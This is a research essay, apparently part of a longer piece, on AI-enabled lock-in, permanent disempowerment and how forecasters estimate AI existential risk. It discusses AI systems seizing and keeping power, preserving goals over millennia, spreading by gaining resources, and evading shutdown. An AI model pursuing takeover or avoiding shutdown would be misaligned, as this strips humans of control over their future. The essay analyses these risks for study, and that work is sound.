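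Foreign rivals are a harder problem for a would-be world ruler. According to the 80,000 Hours article, the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak, the Mongols ruled about 30 percent of humanity, and communist governments ruled about a third in the mid-1980s. None came close to ruling everyone. MacAskill thinks this could change if AI systems speed up AI research, because a country with a small lead could then pull far ahead.

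Rivals also make succession harder for a totalitarian state. Caplan argues that such a state has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, but those leaders may lose faith in the system when they see how others live. A world government would not face this choice, so he considers it the main political danger, even if people create it to protect themselves from other catastrophes.

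A regime might last without conquering the world if defense became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until someone invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks a future defensive advantage could be permanent if people had already discovered nearly every useful technology. Countries might also have AI systems enforce treaties between them indefinitely. Both arrangements could protect a dictatorship's borders, but they would protect free countries too, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

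Loss of information is the most technical of the five causes. Someone who stores three copies of a file can compare them regularly and correct any digit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a chance p of an error in a given digit between checks, the majority is wrong with a probability of about

3p²

If p is one in a million, this is 3 in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it would not hold if a hacker changed all the copies at once or if the copies shared a flaw from the start.

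Copying a goal perfectly also doesn't settle what it means. Americans have preserved every word of their Constitution for more than two centuries and still disagree about how to apply it. Restarting the original AGI would help because, unlike a text, it could answer questions. But after 10,000 years it would have to judge situations that nobody imagined when it was trained, and detect deception by successors much more capable than itself.

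A regime would not need all these protections on its first day. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten terms, each twice as long as the one before, would total 10,230 years. If the rulers had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each term, they would have a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten. A regime with a 10 percent chance of losing power in each century would have only a 3-in-100,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

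Even the regime with doubling terms would eventually fall if the risk per term stayed at 10 percent. It would have a real chance of lasting forever only if the risk also shrank. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with every term, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Permanence therefore depends on whether rulers can keep making themselves safer faster than new dangers appear. We can't answer this from past regimes, because none had AI to help it.

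### Drift, error and competition

In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that no regime could oppress people for thousands of generations. Oppressed people would keep looking for weaknesses, and those who found them would have more children. An AI system with fixed values couldn't adapt to new kinds of resistance. If its values could change, it might keep up, but it would stop pursuing its original goals, so its form of oppression would not be permanent.

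This leaves out a third possibility, that an AI ruler might change its methods while keeping its goals, as a chess program can learn new openings and still aim for checkmate. It could also adapt within days, while people evolve over generations. One commenter on the post compared the regime to an animal's body, which has to stop its own cells from multiplying out of control. Multicellular life has managed this for hundreds of millions of years, although the control often fails in individual animals, causing cancer.

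The psychologist's argument is stronger as a warning that goals are hard to preserve. Even if training produced the intended goals, researchers would have to keep them stable while the system became much more capable, which they have no experience of doing. Competition could make this harder. If many AI systems copied and modified themselves, the ones best at gaining resources would spread, whatever goals their developers had given them.

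But drift among the rulers may not return power to the ruled. Between the Persian conquest of 343 BCE and the revolution of 1952, Egypt's rulers were Persian, Greek, Roman, Arab, Turkish and Albanian by origin, among others, and hardly any came from the native population. None of these changes of regime restored Egyptian self-government. One AI system could likewise replace another many times without people regaining control. Permanent disempowerment is therefore easier to achieve than a permanent regime, and drift is a weaker objection to it.

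The psychologist also doubts that powerful AI systems would have a reason to control people for thousands of years. If the systems wanted human labor, they would eventually find a substitute that used fewer resources. Long domination could then end in extinction rather than freedom, although the systems might keep people alive because they cared about them a little.

MacAskill considers the broader objection that the effects of most events fade over time. In reply, he compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows that constant change in the past is compatible with stability later, but it doesn't establish that history will settle too. His case for stability depends on technologies that nobody has built.

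Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he called lock-in a weak point of that argument, describing his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since written one, but an engineering argument that lock-in is feasible can't show how likely anyone is to achieve it.

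80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent. It assumes a 5 percent chance that a dictator would succeed if the technology existed and he tried, partly because it expects other people to resist. The organization stresses that it is very unsure. The estimate is also mainly about human dictators, so it leaves out most ways that AI systems could take control for themselves.

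Caplan estimated on Econlib (2008) that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That would be a catastrophe, but not necessarily a permanent one. If people had a 10 percent chance of recovering each century, more than a third of such governments would last 1,000 years, but almost none would last 10,000.

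### Can anyone measure lost potential?

Even without a dictator or an AI takeover, the future could fall far short of what was possible. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means close to the greatest possible control over nature. An unrecoverable collapse would count, and so would a comfortable world that banned new research in 2050 and never lifted the ban. In flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity but uses it in a way that is badly and permanently flawed. For instance, people might fill the galaxy with machines that seem happy but have no experiences.

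In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in his *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) divides efforts to improve the long-term future into those that help humanity survive and those that help it flourish if it does. He argues that failing to flourish is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably harder to make progress on.

MacAskill's view that flourishing is a larger problem than survival depends on how far futures in which humanity survives fall short of the best possible one. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and its future, if it survives, will on average be half as good as the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 45 percent of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 50 percent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90 percent. But if surviving futures were already 95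 percent as good as the best one, guaranteeing survival would add 9.5 percentage points and perfecting those futures only 4.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the gap is large because even a rich and abundant future could contain a moral catastrophe, and a truly great future is a narrow target. How narrow depends partly on how flaws combine. If a future scores 80 percent on each of ten things that matter, its average score is 80 percent. But if the scores multiply, because a failure in one area spoils the others, the result is

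0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A society might be free, peaceful and rich but treat billions of conscious AI systems as property. People would disagree about whether it was a good society with one terrible flaw or whether the flaw ruined nearly everything else. We can't settle that disagreement by looking at historical records.

No record can set a limit on lost potential either. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues calculated the survival-record bound using an event that people would notice and a period in which it could have happened. Lost potential has neither, because it is the difference between the actual future and one that never happens. If the Roman Empire had industrialized in the year 200, people today might be far better off, or a nuclear war might have killed everyone in 400. Humanity may already have lost a much better future through a decision no historian has noticed. Our record would look the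 same whether that loss was large or zero, so every possible amount has a relative likelihood of 1.

The size of the loss also depends on what people value. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. If humanity lived happily and freely around the sun for a billion years but never settled another star, someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of good lives could say humanity had wasted almost all its potential. Most people would probably call that future a great success. People on each side could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

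Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (who compiled the dataset on states) make a related criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that defining existential risk by lost potential assumes a contested ideal of the future, in which humanity transforms itself through technology and spreads into space. Most people have had no say in that ideal and may not share it. Some philosophers also deny that anyone is harmed when happy people never come into existence. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone alive, and a future with fewer people than possible is not a comparable loss.

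MacAskill's best answer is that people who worry about the long-term effects of extinction or AI takeover already compare futures that nobody can observe. He thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build a civilization of their own. Anyone who thinks extinction or AI takeover would make the distant future worse has to judge that human civilization would have been better than its replacement.

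This answer is convincing about the distant future, but counting deaths is still different from counting missed opportunities. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, whatever the future would otherwise have held. Permanent disempowerment would deprive living people and their descendants of influence over their own lives. A critic who refuses to count lost potential can still call both of these catastrophes, but has no reason to say the same of a happy civilization that never left the solar system.

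## How do risk estimates change when outcomes short of extinction are counted?

Researchers cannot calculate the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment from historical records, so they ask people for their best guesses. The answers depend heavily on which outcomes the question covers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues questioned forecasters who doubted that AI was very dangerous and others who were worried about it. The skeptics gave a median chance of 0.12 percent that AI would cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100. When the question also covered disasters that people would survive, their median rose to 7.6 percent, and the worried forecasters' median rose from 20 to 35 percent.

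To measure how counting outcomes short of extinction changes a risk estimate, we need to compare answers from the same people. Otherwise a narrow outcome can look more likely than a wider one that includes it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 percent. Their estimate was much higher, even though extinction is the narrower outcome, because they disagreed with Ord about nuclear war.

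### Estimates by individuals

Ord's best-known estimate is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from any cause over the next century. Most of that risk comes from AI, which he put at one in ten. Both figures include outcomes short of extinction, and he did not say how much of either was extinction alone. He also warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

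Christiano is one of the few people to have given separate estimates for mass death and for a wider set of bad outcomes. In 2023 he gave a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of building AI able to replace human labor, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in the same period. The second estimate is 2.3 times the first. It combines 22 percent for an AI takeover, 9 percent for mass death from other causes such as war, and 15 percent for other lasting mistakes, which could include a permanent dystopia. The ratio to extinction alone is probably higher, because he defined "most people" as more than half, so the 20 percent also covers disasters that leave many survivors.

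*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the 46 percent after a survey figure for extinction risk, though it warns that people define "doom" differently. Someone who took the 46 percent as a chance of extinction would have a figure more than twice even Christiano's estimate of mass death.

Christiano said his numbers deserved only half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent on another. We can therefore be less confident in the ratio of 2.3 than in the ordering, which puts a ruined future as more likely than mass death.

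Two other estimates cover more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It is unclear from either phrase whether people survive or whether the damage is permanent.

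Some recent estimates do refer to extinction itself. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates of extinction risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such conditions can affect an estimate as much as the choice of outcome does. Christiano estimated a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by people would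 take over, but said the chance would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to have the same forecasters give separate estimates for extinction, meaning a world population below 5,000, and for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

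The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together. The tournament's full results also give medians for AI alone:

| Group and cause | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| AI experts, AI only | 3% | 12% | 4 |
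| Superforecasters, AI only | 0.38% | 2.13% | 5.6 |

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe was less likely than the experts did, and also that a smaller share of catastrophes would kill everyone. The two groups therefore disagreed about extinction partly because they disagreed about how likely humanity is to survive a catastrophe. For AI, the experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction, but less than six times for catastrophe.

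We can learn little about disempowerment from these ratios. The Black Death killed more than a tenth of humanity without permanently ruining its future, so most of the outcomes added by the wider question might not be existential catastrophes. And if AI systems took control of the world without killing many people, that would not count under either question.

The forecasters' answers also reflected their general outlook. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them to write persuasive arguments.

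### Why the skeptics' estimates rise so much

Rosenberg and his co-authors wanted to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people skeptical of the danger from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants read each other's arguments and talked by video, and each group learned to summarize the other's position well. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

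The main question asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but it defined the term more narrowly than Ord does. It counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If AI systems took over and kept billions of people alive in a booming economy, the answer would be no, even if those people had permanently lost control of their future.

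A separate survey covered six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction, caused by people using AI to bring it about, by an AI system intentionally, or by an AI system accidentally. The others were the loss of half the world's population, a large fall in well-being from human misuse of AI, and a large fall in well-being from accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals. A fall counted as large if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country at the time was Bolivia, at 5.7.

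| Question | Skeptics | Concerned group | How many times higher the concerned estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

When outcomes short of extinction are counted, the skeptics' estimate for this century is 63 times as high, and the concerned group's is 1.75 times as high. Over 1,000 years, the skeptics' estimate is 250 times their original one. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

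The two groups' answers on extinction explain the ratios. The skeptics' medians for the three forms of extinction add up to 0.06 percent, and the concerned group's add up to 15.5 percent. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up exactly, but these totals suggest that the skeptics expect fewer than 1 in 100 of these bad outcomes to be extinctions, while the concerned group expects nearly half to be. If the skeptics are right, we can learn almost nothing about the disasters they expect AI to cause from an upper limit on extinction risk.

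The skeptics gave a 4 percent chance that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's estimate. This outcome could account for about half of the skeptics' 7.6 percent estimate. It would be terrible, but it could be temporary, because the question did not require the fall to last.

Lengthening the period raises the skeptics' estimate for a different reason. A 7.6 percent risk by 2100 is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year. If that rate continued for 1,000 years, the total risk would be

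1 − e^(−0.00103 × 1,000) ≈ 64%

The skeptics' actual figure is 30 percent. A smaller yearly risk over a much longer time is enough to produce it, so they don't have to believe that AI will become more dangerous after 2100. The concerned group expects nearly all the danger to come early, with medians of 35 percent before 2100, 3 percent in the following century, and 1 percent in the eight centuries after that.

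One skeptic, whom the study calls Blake, gave a 0.2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but a 1.5 percent chance that AI would kill at least 60 percent of humanity within five years. Blake gave two reasons for the higher number. Killing 60 percent of people is far easier than killing everyone, and the wider question counted any catastrophe that would not have happened without recent AI. By 2100 AI might be part of nearly everything, so almost any disaster other than an asteroid strike could qualify. This second reason depends on how the question defines a catastrophe caused by AI rather than on how dangerous AI is.

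On the question closest to disempowerment, participants gave a year instead of a probability. This was the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, although three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

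Assuming participants chose the year by which they thought a loss of human dominance was more likely than not, the typical concerned participant gave it at least a 50 percent chance by 2045. That is at least 2.5 times the 20 percent chance the group gave existential catastrophe by 2100. But some participants thought the loss would not necessarily be bad, and the question did not ask whether it would be permanent. The answers suggest that the concerned group considers a loss of human dominance much more likely than extinction, but they do not show how likely that loss is to be catastrophic.

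### Surveys that join extinction and disempowerment

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 researchers who responded.

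This question covers permanent disempowerment, which the tournament left out, but it combines that outcome with extinction, so the answers don't give a separate estimate for either. A researcher who answered 5 percent might have meant 4 percent for extinction and 1 percent for disempowerment, or the reverse. That researcher's estimate for either outcome alone can be at most 5 percent.

The IFLScience article *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* mistakenly called the 5 percent a mean. The mean is more than three times as high because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

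The estimates depended partly on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some researchers how likely AI advances in general were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked about a specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems," and their median was 10 percent. The narrower question should have received the lower answer, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause these outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline to the general question left the median at 5 percent.

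When asked how good or bad advanced AI would be, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41 and 51 percent gave more than a 10 percent chance. The share was lower for "extremely bad" outcomes even though that category sounds wider. That question's format may explain the difference, because researchers had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

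Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that used a version of the same question at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent and the median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The organizers had added a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded, but they also note that people chose to attend, and those who did were probably more worried than most.

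*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the same survey question from 241 AI models by 33 developers. The models learned from text in which people discuss these risks, so their agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence that either group is right. Their 10 percent estimate, like the researchers' 5 percent, is a single figure for both outcomes.

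### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years:

| AI progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
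|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The experts' figure is between 12 and 62 times their estimate for a catastrophe by the same year, depending on how fast AI progresses. The ratio is high because the threshold is low. An accident on a railway or at a chemical plant could also kill 50 people, and it wouldn't threaten civilization.

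A question about democracy came closer to measuring disempowerment. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Their citizens would lose political influence, but the loss would not be worldwide and people could reverse it. As a measure of permanent disempowerment, the question wrongly counts temporary losses and misses cases where AI systems take power in a country that still holds elections.

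Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into a single probability requires the chance of each scenario. An earlier report from the panel gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, but the question had asked what share of panelists would later say that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. That share is not the probability of the scenario, because someone could expect 23 percent of panelists to say so and still be sure that they would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

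*New paper*, a summary of a 2026 study of 272 AI experts, sets a different threshold. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts gave a chance of more than 10 percent within five years for each of 18 types of risk. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be

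1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But one disaster could belong to several types, for example if a cyberattack also spread false information, so the total could be only a little above 10 percent. Neither figure measures how likely people are to lose control of their future, because a company could lose $100 billion without anyone else losing power.

### Do the ratios reflect evidence or wording?

A category that includes extinction and lesser disasters must be at least as probable as extinction alone, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a lower estimate. A higher estimate is therefore not evidence of anything by itself, but the size of the increase can show how often the forecaster expects a disaster to stop short of extinction.

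The skeptics expected this because many of them doubted that an AI system would want to kill everyone or could find every survivor. Those doubts fit RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause. The concerned participants' ratio was low because they expected powerful AI to be much more deadly, and the skeptics' ratio was high partly because they held the opposite view of how AI systems would treat people.

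But when a ratio's denominator is tiny, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot. If the skeptics' median for existential catastrophe were 1 percent instead of 0.12 percent, their ratio would fall from 63 to 7.6, even if their other estimates stayed the same. The difference in percentage points would change much less. Although the skeptics' estimate grows by a larger factor, counting the wider outcomes adds about 7.5 points to their risk for this century, compared with 15 points for the concerned group.

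The format of the answer can greatly change estimates of very small risks. In a public survey by the researchers running the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. When a reader of the institute's announcement asked whether the experts' estimates were just a product of the percentage format, an institute employee, giving a personal view, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it probably mattered less in the tournament. The employee reasoned that most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

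This reply is reasonable, but the tournament did not test it. Another reader suspected that the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds format had more effect than the format itself. In either case, an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 1,000, enough to create or remove a ratio of 63. The ratios between 2 and 6 are better evidence of what forecasters believe about severity, because they come from estimates of about half a percent or more, where the format probably matters less.

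These forecasts may be wrong, and few of the ratios measure the outcomes that matter most here. The tournament and the 2026 panel extended the question to smaller disasters, whereas Christiano extended it to permanent losses that people survive. Only his ratio therefore shows how much of someone's total estimate for existential catastrophe comes from outcomes other than mass death, and it is one person's guess.

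### Can such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past cases or from a well-tested theory. They find neither for extinction by AI, which leaves personal judgment expressed as a number. Freitas-Groff tries to supply past cases with his reference classes, but his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to settle much.

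They add that nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging such unlikely events. Suppose someone gives a 0.1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none happens. The record looks perfect, but if each event had really had a 1 percent chance, there would still have been a 37 percent chance that none would happen. One skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a billion, and no realistic number of questions could show whether that person can tell one in a billion from one in a million.

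Counting outcomes short of extinction solves only part of this problem. People can check a forecast of a disaster that kills 50 people, and perhaps learn from its errors. They could also notice that AI systems had taken control, but they couldn't tell whether that was permanent.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of its survey of AI researchers says that critics have underestimated the survey's reliability because of misunderstandings, perhaps partly because a short write-up of the 2022 survey explained too little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Similar response rates help to show that the answers represent what AI researchers think, but they can't show that AI researchers are good at predicting extinction.

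Karger, who helped run both the tournament and the follow-up study, says that experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, but that published estimates give people a common starting point and make it easier to see where they disagree. The comparison between skeptics and concerned participants supports him. The two groups were far apart on extinction this century but close on serious harm over 1,000 years, which would have been hard to discover without numbers.

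Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not choose a policy because the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 percent. Their objection also applies to reassuring numbers, so an estimate of 0.12 percent does not justify doing nothing either. They recommend policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, and some of the forecasters seem to agree. One skeptic wrote that governments should respond the same way whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent, because both are far too high.

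Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, so governments know what to watch for. The median skeptic would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower it from 25 to 2 percent if, by then, most experts who had studied the problem accepted a theoretical solution for giving AI systems the right goals. One of the best questions for bringing the two groups together was whether AI models could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown by 2030. But Rosenberg and his co-authors found that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.
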